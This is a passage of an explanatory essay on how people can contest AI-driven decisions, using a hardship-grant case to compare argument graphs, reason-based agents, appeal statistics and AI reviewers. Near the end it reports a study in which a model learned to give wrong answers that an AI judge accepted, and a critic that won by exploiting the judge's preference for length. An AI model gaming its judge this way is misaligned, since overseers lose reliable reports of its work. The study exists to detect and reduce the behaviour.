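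where v₁ to vₙ are the strengths of the individual attackers or supporters. Two attackers of 0.5 combine to 0.75, so a second argument adds less than the first, and the total never exceeds 1. If there are no attackers, the combined attack is 0.

Let b be the starting strength of the argument under attack or support, A the combined attack and S the combined support. Then

final strength = b − b(A − S) if A is larger,

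final strength = b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S is larger,

and the strength stays at b if they are equal. For Ms R., the grant ends at 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.45, and the agency refuses her.

On appeal she adds an argument that the gap was parental leave, and the reviewer gives it a strength of 0.8. It attacks the gap argument, whose strength falls to 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12. The support from her low income now outweighs the gap argument, so the grant's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.12) = 0.69.

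| Argument | Starting strength | Final strength before the appeal | Final strength after the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her income is low (supports the grant) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| She had an employment gap (attacks the grant) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| The gap was parental leave (attacks the gap argument) | 0.8 | not yet in the graph | 0.8 |
| She should get the grant | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

She does not need the leave argument to have a strength of exactly 0.8. The grant reaches 0.5 once the gap argument falls to 0.5, and a leave argument with a strength of 0.17 is enough for that. She also does not have to find out where the 0.6 came from, because with the leave argument at 0.8, even a gap argument at the maximum strength of 1 would fall to 0.2, and she would still get the grant. With the original reward model, her case depended on how much the gap had lowered her score.

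The agency could reply that the fund is for people with recent earnings, which attacks the leave argument. If the reply had a strength of 0.7, the leave argument would drop to 0.24, the gap argument would recover to 0.46, and the grant would end at 0.52. Ms R. would still win narrowly, but she would lose if the reply had a strength of 0.9. The strengths serve the same purpose as the ranking of arguments that Algocate needs, so the quality of the whole procedure depends on where they come from.

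### Choices inside the calculation

DF-QuAD is one of several rules. Another, called quadratic energy, adds the strengths of the supporting arguments, subtracts those of the attacking arguments, and then shrinks small differences. Under that rule, Ms R.'s grant would go from 0.495 to 0.509, so she would still lose and then win, but by much smaller margins. For other applicants, the two rules give different decisions. If two supporting arguments of 0.5 face one attack of 0.8, the applicant loses under DF-QuAD, which combines the supporters to 0.75, but wins under quadratic energy, which adds them to 1.0.

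Choosing between these rules means deciding how much a second reason should add to a first. This is a policy question with no single correct answer, and an applicant might reasonably want to dispute the choice. A rule can also make a cut-off meaningless. For example, *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) uses a formula that gives any argument with nothing for or against it a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, so an argument that somebody rated at 0 would still pass a cut-off of 0.5.

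Duplicate arguments are also a problem, because DF-QuAD counts them separately. If the graph contains both "she had a six-month gap" and "her work history is not continuous", each at 0.6, DF-QuAD combines them to 0.84 and the grant falls to 0.33, even though they make the same point. If Ms R. then attacks only the first by citing her leave, the grant recovers only to 0.43 and the refusal stands, although she has answered the agency's one real objection. She would have to notice the duplicate and attack it too, or ask the reviewer to delete it.

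Small changes in the strengths can also matter. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose using graphs to rank options, such as possible treatments for a patient, and leaving the final decision to a person. They say a good ranking must be stable under small changes, but that it is unclear whether existing rules provide this stability. In Ms R.'s original graph, for example, lowering the strength of the gap argument from 0.6 to 0.5 would have been enough to get her the grant.

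### Language models that write the arguments

Somebody has to write the arguments and set their strengths. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) used a language model for both. The model writes arguments for and against a claim, can add arguments for and against those, and gives each argument a starting strength. DF-QuAD then calculates the strength of the claim, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

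One example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model answered "false" both when asked directly and when prompted to reason step by step. The argumentative system generated a supporting argument, scored 0.85, that the works were once controversial, and an attacking argument, scored 0.70, about a lack of precise historical records. The claim's final score was 0.75, so the system labelled it true.

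Under DF-QuAD, those two arguments bring a claim to 0.75 only if it started at about 0.71. From a neutral 0.5, it would have reached 0.575. Most of the result therefore came from the claim's starting strength, for which the graph contains no argument.

Freedman and colleagues describe their graphs as faithful explanations, and the graphs are faithful to the calculation because the program computes the answer from the graph alone. A language model's written reasoning isn't guaranteed to show what produced its answer. But the graph does not explain why the model wrote these arguments and not others, or why it gave one of them a strength of 0.85. If a model trained on caseworkers' choices had learned a bias against people with gaps, it could produce a gap argument with a strength of 0.9, and the graph would show that strength accurately without showing the bias behind it.

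They also say that a change to the graph will have a measurable effect on the output, but that effect may be too small to change the decision. And under DF-QuAD, if one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 however weak the others are, so an applicant who refuted all the others would gain nothing.

Freedman and colleagues accept that strengths are subjective and that people would probably rate the same argument very differently, so they tested whether the final answers were right rather than comparing the model's ratings with human ones. On three sets of claims, adapted from general and medical question sets, the system did about as well as asking the model directly. This is reasonable evidence that the strengths are useful on average, but it does not help much when someone disputes a single strength, because a graph can reach the right answer with two wrong strengths that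 cancel out.

Earlier researchers rated arguments by having people compare them in pairs, which Freedman and colleagues considered too expensive. Reward models are trained on the same kind of comparisons, so an agency could use one to set the strengths in its graph. Each strength would again be a number without a reason, but it would be attached to a sentence that Ms R. can read and attack. Her leave argument would defeat the gap argument whatever strength the reward model had given it.

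This works only if the learned numbers are confined to individual arguments. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, the agent that writes an argument also assigns its starting strength. If the same model rated Ms R.'s leave argument and gave it 0.1, the grant would rise only to 0.48 and she would lose. When a person appeals, a different reviewer should therefore rate her argument and be required to give a reason for the number.

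### The price in accuracy

More recent tests are less favourable to argumentative language models. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) used six collections of real debates and discussions. The task was to predict the outcome, such as which side won over the audience or whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case.

| Method | Accuracy |
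|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues' method | about 65% |
| Asking the language model directly | 74.4% |
| A model that returns only a probability | 77.0% |
| Han and colleagues' own method | 78.4% |

Han and colleagues improved on the earlier method by having a language model argue from the point of view of each speaker in the debate. They also replaced the conclusion's neutral starting strength of 0.5 with the probability from the model in the third row, which had read the whole debate and returned a number without a reason. Accuracy fell when they went back to the neutral start.

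So the most accurate graph started from an unexplained verdict and improved on it by 1.4 percentage points. If a model of this kind had started Ms R's grant at 0.15, her leave argument would have raised it only to 0.47. She would have lost because of a starting strength she could not contest, even though she had refuted the one argument against her. An agency that wants applicants to be able to win by argument should start every grant at the same published strength, even if its predictions get somewhat worse.

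Predicting who won a debate is also a different task from deciding who should get a grant, so a loss of accuracy on the first is weak evidence about the second.

Han and colleagues' other method checks factual claims against retrieved documents. Where two documents conflict, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and a program works out which documents survive. A language model then answers using the documents, with the survivors marked. In all six settings tested, a version that kept only the surviving documents did better than answering from all the documents. But because a language model again makes the final decision, the graph of attacks no longer guarantees a faithful explanation.

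### One graph for every applicant

If a language model writes a new graph for each applicant, Ms R.'s correction applies only to her case. ArgEval, which Dejl and colleagues built to allow global contestation, avoids this by writing its graphs once, from guidelines, and reusing them across cases.

The method first lists the possible decisions from the guidelines. For each one, a language model writes arguments for and against, and gives each argument a strength and a condition for when it applies. To decide a case, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the description. The program then removes every argument whose condition the facts do not meet, and uses DF-QuAD to calculate the result from the remaining arguments.

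The agency could build such a graph from the rules of its fund. The gap argument would apply to anyone with a gap of six months or more. Once a reviewer had added the leave argument for Ms R., it would also apply to anyone later whose gap was parental leave. Users can also contest ArgEval's list of facts to extract. Ms R. could ask the agency to add parental leave to that list, since its form has omitted it from the start.

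Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for the brain tumour glioblastoma. They used four clinical guidelines and kept nine common treatments. An oncologist helped them choose four facts that affect treatment, such as the patient's age and the tumour's location. They combined these facts in every possible way and added the patient's sex, which should make no difference. This gave 360 patients, and they had a language model write a description of each. They then used rules that the oncologist had reviewed to label each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which gave 3,240 labels.

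The table gives the share of scores that fell in the range for their label. The ranges overlap, so a score of 0.6 counts as correct for both "recommended" and "maybe recommended". The two columns are for two small open language models.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Argumentative language model, best version | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, worst to best of eight versions | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% |

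The best version of ArgEval did slightly better than any other method, but the spread in performance between versions is a serious weakness, since they differ only in technical settings, such as whether arguments can have arguments of their own. The versions that let the model set a starting strength for each treatment did especially badly, probably because a treatment that is good in general can be wrong for a particular patient. A mistake in a shared graph also affects every patient, just as a correction does. ArgEval needed much less computation than the other methods, since a language model only has to extract the facts of each new case.

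For their contestation study, Dejl and colleagues took a version of ArgEval with moderate results and looked at a single patient. It rightly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked surgery and a longer course, both unsuitable, above a chemotherapy drug that was a possible option. The graph for the longer course included the right objection, that older patients usually do better with the shorter one, but four supporting arguments outweighed it. The researchers strengthened the attacking arguments slightly and weakened the supporting ones. The graph for surgery was sound, but the system had not recognised that the graph's warnings applied to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. To correct this, the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two facts.

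These corrections raised the share of matching scores across all 360 patients from 80.1% to 87.8%, a gain of about 250 scores. A standard measure of how well the treatments were ranked rose from 0.965 to 0.978, where 1 is perfect. This is the clearest demonstration so far that challenging one decision can improve many others in such a system.

The conditions were favourable, though. The patients covered every combination of a few facts, so a third of them had a tumour in the thalamus, and one correction about the thalamus could affect 120 people. The labels came from fixed rules, which makes mistakes regular and easy to repair. The people who made the corrections had built the system and knew the right answers. After the corrections, this version only did as well as asking the same language model directly, although nobody could have corrected that model in the same way.

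The two repairs also differ in how much they affect other cases. If Ms R.'s agency lowered the gap argument from 0.6 to 0.4, she would get the grant at 0.55, but so would everyone with the same income and a gap of any kind. Adding a leave argument with its own condition would help only parents. A reviewer who wants to correct the reason, and not just the result, should normally prefer to add the leave argument.

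### Calculating which change would alter the outcome

In a large graph, it can be hard to see what to contest. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the result a person wants. The person chooses which arguments may change, and a program searches for new starting strengths that would produce that result, preferably with the smallest total change. In the paper's example, a credit application fails because the argument for rejecting it ends up stronger than the argument for accepting it. The program looks for changes to the starting strengths of two earlier arguments that would reverse that.

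Sometimes no such change exists, for instance if none of the arguments that may change is connected to the decision. In other cases one is hard to find, because raising an argument's strength a little can help while raising it further can hurt. Kampik and colleagues tested a search program on randomly generated graphs. It always succeeded on graphs built to have a solution, and almost always when every argument could change. When only some arguments could change, it often failed, and a failed search did not show whether a solution existed.

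The smallest change may be one that nobody can justify. For Ms R., either lowering the gap argument by 0.1 or raising the income argument by 0.1 would bring the grant to 0.5. But the smallest change is to raise the starting strength of the grant from 0.5 to 0.56, which has nothing to do with her circumstances. The method also changes only the strengths of arguments already in the graph, so it could show her that the gap argument was worth attacking, but not that parental leave was the way to attack it.

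In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) change the weights of the links between arguments instead. Each weight, from 0 to 1, multiplies an argument's strength before it counts toward the next argument. They describe a starting strength as prior belief in an argument and a weight as the argument's relevance to the discussion. This suits Ms R., who does not deny that the gap exists but could argue that it matters less to a hardship fund than the agency assumed. A weight of 0.83 or less on that link would get her the grant. Their program finds such weights by measuring how sensitive the result is to each one and adjusting them step by step. They too tested their program on artificial graphs.

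After losing the appeal, the agency could use either program just as effectively to find small changes that would restore the refusal, then make them and describe them as a routine adjustment. A rule against this would be easy to state: nobody may change a strength or weight without recording a reason that would apply equally to other applicants.

### Reasons with priorities

The numbers are the hardest part of an argument graph to defend. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) uses an order of priority instead. It builds on the philosopher John Horty's model of reasons as default rules. A default links a type of fact to something a person or machine ought to do, unless a default with higher priority requires something incompatible. A reason theory is a set of defaults and their priorities.

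Their example is a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. Under one default, the robot should wait if a person is on the bridge. Under a second, it should rescue a person who is drowning. If somebody on the bridge blocks the way to somebody drowning, the robot cannot do both, and the second default takes priority.

The robot learns these defaults from a judge, who tells it what it should have done and why. Unlike the caseworkers' comparisons, this feedback includes a reason that the system can store and apply again.

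*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to AI agents in general. In the GRACE design, one part uses a reason theory to work out which kinds of action are permissible. The original agent chooses among them, and a separate module blocks anything else. A moral advisor, who might be a person or a committee, gives feedback of the form "this was wrong, for reason P, and you should have done that instead".

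They follow an imaginary AI therapist through one such revision. The therapist starts with two defaults, protecting private information and following the patient's explicit wishes, and the second has priority. A patient then writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so the first default forbids the therapist from disclosing it. The therapist cannot call for help without saying where he is, so it does nothing.

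The advisor objects that the system should have reported the risk instead of doing nothing, because harm was foreseeable. The system has no default about this, so it adds one to report the risk if harm is foreseeable. It gives the new default priority over every default that had applied in the case, here only the one about privacy.

Later the patient sends the same message but also asks the system not to intervene. All three defaults now apply. Reporting the risk takes priority over privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the patient's wishes, because he had expressed none in the earlier case. The system therefore treats both reporting and not intervening as permissible, and the original agent chooses between them. It may well choose correctly, but its choice is as opaque as any other output of a neural network. In the 2024 version, the robot would choose at random. Either way, the choice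 has no stated reason in the case where a person would most want one, although the missing ranking is visible and the advisor can add it with another correction.

### Does a single policy prevent contestation?

Jahn and colleagues argue that most current AI agents compress their goals and the norms they should follow into a single policy. Among other problems, this creates what they call a contestability deficit, in which the people affected "lack meaningful points of intervention to challenge, justify, and revise decisions". If a decision rests on defaults instead, people can challenge the specific default they dispute, rather than only the output.

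This describes a policy trained on a learned reward quite well. If such a policy refused Ms R. and she objected that her gap was parental leave, the developers could at most turn her objection into new training examples, and correcting a reward model that way has side effects that are hard to predict. But the argument is stronger for later cases than for hers. A caseworker with the power to pay her can reverse the refusal without changing the policy, but the agency lacks a way to apply that decision to the next parent.

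A reason theory would provide one, if the reviewer stated the reason carefully. Suppose the agency has a default to pay people with low incomes and another, with higher priority, to refuse people with long gaps. The reviewer reports that the agency should have paid a refused applicant because the gap was parental leave. If the system revised itself as in the therapy example, it would add the default "if the gap was parental leave, pay" and rank it above the other two.

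The next parent with a low income would then get the grant, but a parent with a high income might get it too, because the new default treats leave as a reason to pay rather than a reason to ignore the gap. An argument graph distinguishes the two, because the leave argument attacks the gap argument without supporting the grant. In a reason theory, the reviewer could avoid the mistake by giving a fuller reason, "her income was low and the gap was parental leave", which the formalism allows. Jahn and colleagues note that a reason theory can only be as good as the feedback it learns from.

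Priorities are also blunter than strengths, because lower-ranked reasons cannot together outweigh a higher-ranked one, however many there are. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, considers a robot that ranks rescuing people above not pushing them into the water, and therefore pushes somebody off a bridge to reach a drowning person. Dargasz calls this arguably sound reasoning. Many people would disagree, but they would know which priority to dispute. Dargasz also treats the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a problem.

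The evidence for these systems is still limited. Dargasz built the first working version, in a simulated bridge world where a rule-based program acted as the judge. The robot learned its duties from feedback and acted on them, though the experiments revealed limitations. GRACE has two proof-of-concept programs, one for trained agents like the robot and one for language models. Jahn and colleagues are developing a full version. They plan to measure how much it reduces performance, how reliably it follows the stated norms, and whether it can learn from real people's advice.

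### Checking what goes into the graph

If Ms R. had lied about her leave, the grant would still have risen to 0.69, because DF-QuAD calculates what follows from the arguments without checking whether they are true. A reviewer has to read the employer's letter and decide whether it is genuine and whether leave excuses the gap. A single strength of 0.8 can confuse these two questions, since it could mean that the reviewer is fairly sure she was on leave or that leave is a good but incomplete excuse. Han and colleagues' method can separate them by using a strength for whether an argument is valid and a weight for how far it bears on the argument it attacks or supports. An agency that did the same could tell Ms R. which of the two it doubted, so she would know whether to send more evidence or a better argument.

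The same applies to the arguments against her. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) suggests that every argument should carry a pointer to the passage it came from. A reviewer who followed the pointer for the gap argument would find a blank on a form that never asked about leave, which is weak support for giving that argument a strength of 0.6.

In GRACE, the advisor always has the final say about the reason theory. That is sensible for safety, but the advisor represents the institution or its overseers, not the person affected. Ms R. could not correct the system herself. She would have to persuade the advisor that the refusal was wrong, so she would still need an ordinary appeal procedure to be heard.

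Checking also takes time. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether inspecting and correcting arguments might take longer than doing the work unaided, and whether people can find the mistakes. ArgEval's graph for the longer course of radiotherapy had six arguments about the treatment, which a doctor could read in a minute. The smallest graphs in Kampik and colleagues' tests had 59 arguments and 816 links. Freedman and colleagues suggest that for large graphs a program could pick out the most influential arguments for people to check. Reviewers would then depend on an explanation computed afterwards, much as they would with a neural network. However, a reviewer who doubted the explanation could delete an argument and recalculate the result by hand.

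## Who reviews an appeal and how often decisions change

Even with an argument graph, a person has to judge whether parental leave excuses Ms R.'s employment gap. The agency could let that person make the whole decision. A caseworker would read her file and her employer's letter, decide whether she should get the grant, and write down why. Nobody would need to know why the original reward model scored her at 1.1, because the new decision would replace the score.

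This is probably the best alternative to explaining the model, and European law already entitles people to human intervention in many automated decisions.

### What a fresh decision solves

The caseworker can take Ms R.'s leave into account, which the model could not. If he refuses her again, he has to give a reason, and she can dispute it before a tribunal.

The caseworker reviewing an appeal also needs a standard to decide by. The cut-off of 1.5 applies to the model's ranking of applicants, and a caseworker with a single file can't tell where it belongs in that ranking. He could compare it with several files that scored close to 1.5, or the agency could write a rule about who qualifies. Without such a standard, reviewers might be more generous than the model, and people who appealed would get grants while others in the same position who didn't appeal got nothing.

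Ms R. still has to know what to send. If the refusal letter gives only her score, she may guess that her income was the problem and send payslips. A caseworker who phoned her and asked about the gap would quickly learn about the leave, and she wouldn't need an explanation of the model.

A fresh decision alone does not help the next parent. The agency could read its reviewers' reasons, notice that several mention parental leave, and change the form, but it could also file them without acting on them.

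Reviewing every refusal would also cost much more than reviewing only those that applicants appeal. Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 people a year, a review takes two hours, and a caseworker works 1,600 hours a year. If 11.5% of the refused applicants appeal, the agency needs about one and a half caseworkers. If it reviewed every refusal, it would need more than twelve and would lose much of what it had saved by automating. Lyons and colleagues warn that sending large numbers of automated decisions to the courts would overwhelm them, and that people tend to see slow and expensive procedures as unfair.

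### How often people appeal and win

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, leave a reported post up or suspend an account. They can complain to the platform for free or take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30% of them.

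Reversal rates vary widely between companies. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. Platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of the contested decisions. YouTube reversed 9.6%, while the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose any of their outcomes.

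In the same six months, users submitted only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided. That rate doesn't necessarily show that the platforms' internal reviews were poor, because an outside body can rule for a user without having reviewed anything.

Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body that hears disputes about Facebook, TikTok and other platforms, asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. In the year to March 2026, 7,378 of its decisions, or 72%, were defaults, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It examined the content in 2,907 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 59% of them. Counting the defaults as wins for users would raise that figure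 to 88%. Defaults may therefore explain much of the 85.5% across all the outside bodies.

The caseload has grown since then. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) reports 43,000 new disputes in the year to September 2026 and a reversal rate of 74% where staff could review the content.

A user who wins by default may gain nothing, because the rulings are not binding and the centre doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry them out. Suspended users do especially badly. By March 2026 the centre had accepted more than 5,000 of their disputes but had obtained the content for fewer than 150, and it overturned about a third of those suspensions. Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the centre requested in the year to September. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article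 21 of the DSA*, an external study published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but depends on better procedures and good-faith cooperation. An outside tribunal hearing Ms R.'s appeal would likewise need the agency to hand over her file and to pay her if she won.

US health insurers publish figures that include people who never appealed. Under prior authorisation, an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay, and some insurers use AI to review the requests. Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run within the federal Medicare programme, fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) compares these plans with government-run traditional Medicare, which requires approval for far fewer services.

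| Refused requests | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022: medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% |

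KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a 2025 appeal success rate of 67% in Medicare Advantage. This isn't necessarily a fall from 80.7%, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers. On the same basis, the rate was 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, which cover people with low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

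One possible reason for the difference is that a failed appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer in Medicare Advantage but not in the other two markets. A federal watchdog has suggested that insurers check their refusals more carefully when they know an outsider will look at them next.

A laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in 2018 and 2019 supports the idea that outside review improves earlier decisions. Participants played a game modelled on content moderation, and the players acting as the platform made more accurate decisions when a complainant could go to an outside reviewer. But the reviewer's ruling was binding, and the complainant paid a fee that she got back only if she won. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, point out that the EU kept neither condition in practice. Its outside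 bodies compete for users, so none charges them a fee, and the platform pays regardless of who wins.

They argue that this arrangement rewards the number of disputes more than the quality of decisions. They write from experience with an industry partnership whose working group consists of platforms, which have an interest in fewer disputes. A fee would also be a poor filter for hardship grants, since the applicants least able to pay it may need the money most.

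### The people who never appeal

In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 11.5% of refusals, and reviewers overturned 80.7% of those, or about 9.3% of all refusals. Nobody reviewed the other 88.5%, roughly 3.6 million. If reviewers had seen every refusal, they would have overturned between 9.3% (if all the unappealed refusals were right) and 97.8% (if all were wrong). The high success rate among people who appealed doesn't narrow that range.

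Some people don't appeal because their cases are weak, but others are ill, don't know that they can appeal, or have a doctor with no time for the paperwork. If mainly people with strong cases appealed, that would explain the figures for medical equipment, where few people appealed and most of them won. It would not explain the figures for Kaiser, whose members appealed about as rarely but won less often than Medicare Advantage members in general.

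An appeal can succeed even if the first decision was made carefully. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document. Ms R.'s refusal would be an example, since the caseworker who read her employer's letter would know something that wasn't on the form.

Low reversal rates are just as ambiguous. YouTube's 9.6% rate could mean that its first decisions were accurate, that its reviewers rarely disagreed with them, or that users filed many hopeless complaints. YouTube seems to believe the last, since it reported more than 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the same six months.

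Making appeals easier should lead some people who don't currently appeal to do so. Reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram had required 11 to 20 clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made binding Meta's promise to cut this to two clicks and make its moderation decisions simpler to challenge.

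To learn how often it is wrong, however, an institution has to review decisions that nobody appealed. Ms R.'s agency could pick 200 unappealed refusals at random and have caseworkers decide them afresh. If they reversed 30, the agency could estimate that they would reverse about 15% of all its unappealed refusals, with a plausible range of 11% to 21%. The caseworkers would have to contact the applicants as well as read the files, or they would miss everyone whose gap was parental leave.

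### Whether a reviewer will disagree with the machine

A review is fresh only if the reviewer is willing to reach a different answer. A caseworker who sees a score of 1.1 next to a cut-off of 1.5 may look for reasons to refuse. He may also worry about having to answer for a grant that goes wrong, when nobody will blame him for following the system.

The reviewer should sometimes follow the model's score. If the model has predicted caseworkers' choices well on similar files, its score is evidence, and a reviewer who ignored it could make more mistakes. That argument is weak for Ms R. because her appeal rests on a fact the model was never given.

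Appeal statistics cannot measure this deference. Insurers reverse most of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appeal, so their reviewers can overturn an earlier decision. But many of these reversals may happen because a doctor sent new records, and such reversals don't show that a reviewer would disagree with a machine on the same evidence.

The agency could run its own experiment by giving the same appeals to two randomly chosen groups of caseworkers and showing the score to only one group. If the group that saw the score upheld 70% of the refusals and the other upheld 50%, seeing the score raised the rate by 20 percentage points. The agency could also show some reviewers a false score in a trial that affected no real applicant. If they upheld more refusals when the displayed score was lower, the score was influencing them regardless of what the file contained.

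Neither test would show which decisions were right. For that, the agency would need a panel with more time and better information, or some later fact, such as whether the applicant was evicted.

A simple precaution is to have the reviewer write down a decision and a reason before seeing the score. This would reduce deference to the score, but not any prejudice the reviewer shares with the agency's caseworkers, whose choices trained the model. A reviewer who has always marked down employment gaps could repeat the model's mistake without ever seeing its output. Research that Lyons and colleagues cite finds that people consider an appeal fairer when somebody new hears it. Ms R.'s new reviewer should be someone whose choices did not train the model.

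The reviewer also needs authority. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) draws on Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, who hold that a person overseeing a system must have access to the reasons that could justify its outputs and the authority to act on them. The agency's reviewer can have the authority without the reasons, in which case he can overrule a score of 1.1 but can't tell whether he is correcting an error or overlooking something the model detected.

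### What affected people ask for

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Sixteen of the homes were in the Netherlands or Spain. The researchers chose seven people each with low, medium and high knowledge of AI.

Each person read a letter, apparently from their own city, accusing them of renting illegally. It warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw an information sheet about the AI system behind the accusation, based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not used. The sheet listed the features that had raised their risk, such as "Street code +3.87" and "Anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5".

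Every participant's first priority was to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not learn this from the list of features. One participant said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." This participant wanted a rule and the fact that broke it, in order to know what to prove. A list of weights for Ms R.'s file would probably disappoint her in the same way.

Most participants who knew little about AI saw no use for information about how the system worked. Those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question the weights, the choice of features and the way developers had built the model. Some people began to doubt the system only when they imagined that they had never rented out their home, because they would then have to prove that no rental had taken place.

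Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, who they thought could handle unclear cases and change the result. Many also wanted the reviewer to understand AI. Many asked for an independent third party who had legal and technical knowledge, knew about similar cases, and could ask questions on their behalf. They thought challenges to the system as a whole were more realistic if people brought them as a group. They broadly agreed that correcting the system's mistakes was not their job, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took.

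The participants were responding to an imagined accusation, and an unusually large share of them had technical or legal training. Researchers can learn from 21 interviews what people might need, but not how common each need is. Still, most of the Australian submissions on appeals also favoured the kinds of review that already exist for human decisions.

Both kinds of evidence concern what people want, and a procedure can satisfy people without correcting errors. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm helped participants divide things within a group. The result seemed fairer to participants when they could correct or appeal it. An agency could exploit this by offering people like Ms R. sympathetic hearings that almost never lead to a grant, so it should publish how often its reviewers change decisions.

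### AI reviewers

When a barrister or caseworker has a long waiting list, the alternative may be another machine. In November 2026 Zoe McCallum wrote in an essay that she would rather have an AI judge than a human one. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarises her argument: an AI system has a complete understanding of the law, the time of day doesn't affect its judgement, and people are far more biased.

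Scale makes the argument stronger. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to issue a decision in the year to March 2026, and it handles a tiny fraction of platform disputes. An AI reviewer could read Ms R.'s letter seconds after it arrived. It could also examine every refusal, including those that people would never appeal.

Downes objects that human judgement responds to countless details that people can sense but cannot explain. This may be true, but it is an awkward defence of human review, because if a caseworker refuses Ms R. over something he senses but cannot explain, she can contest his decision no more easily than the reward model's.

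A more serious worry is that an AI reviewer may respond to things other than the merits of an appeal. Irrelevant labels can sway language models that judge texts, and reward models sometimes favour wrong answers that agree with a user. Both sides in an appeal have a reason to look for such weaknesses.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it according to how often a smaller Gemini model judged its final answers correct. During training, the first model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge approved more answers as training went on, but its verdicts became less accurate, and the share of correct answers eventually fell.

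Adding a critic, trained to argue that the answer was wrong, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. But in early trials the critic's arguments grew longer until it won almost every time, apparently because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its arguments to 150 words, which left it less room to explain a subtle error.

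These results support letting both sides argue before an AI reviewer, but the sides in an appeal aren't evenly matched. An agency that answers thousands of appeals can learn which replies succeed, while Ms R. writes one letter. Kenton and colleagues could detect the judge's decline because each problem had a known answer. Whether parental leave should excuse an employment gap has no known answer, so an agency might not notice that its reviewer had begun to reward a style of argument. A stronger judge than the small model in this experiment would be harder to fool, but the people and models arguing before it will also improve.

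Diakopoulos argues that AI systems can't and shouldn't referee these disputes. He describes a challenge as an argument over facts and norms. If a bank refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high for her income, she may reply that its figures are wrong, or that a principle of fair lending should override its policy. He also stresses power, because an institution left to itself may deny responsibility, withhold information or delay. Courts, political bodies and the press can each pressure it to explain itself or change course.

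His position is more convincing about norms than about facts. A language model could check whether the dates in the employer's letter match Ms R.'s gap, and a person could check the result. But someone who can be held responsible should decide whether a hardship fund treats parents on leave as employed, because that is a decision about public money. An AI reviewer would also lack a tribunal's independence if the agency had chosen and instructed it and could replace it.

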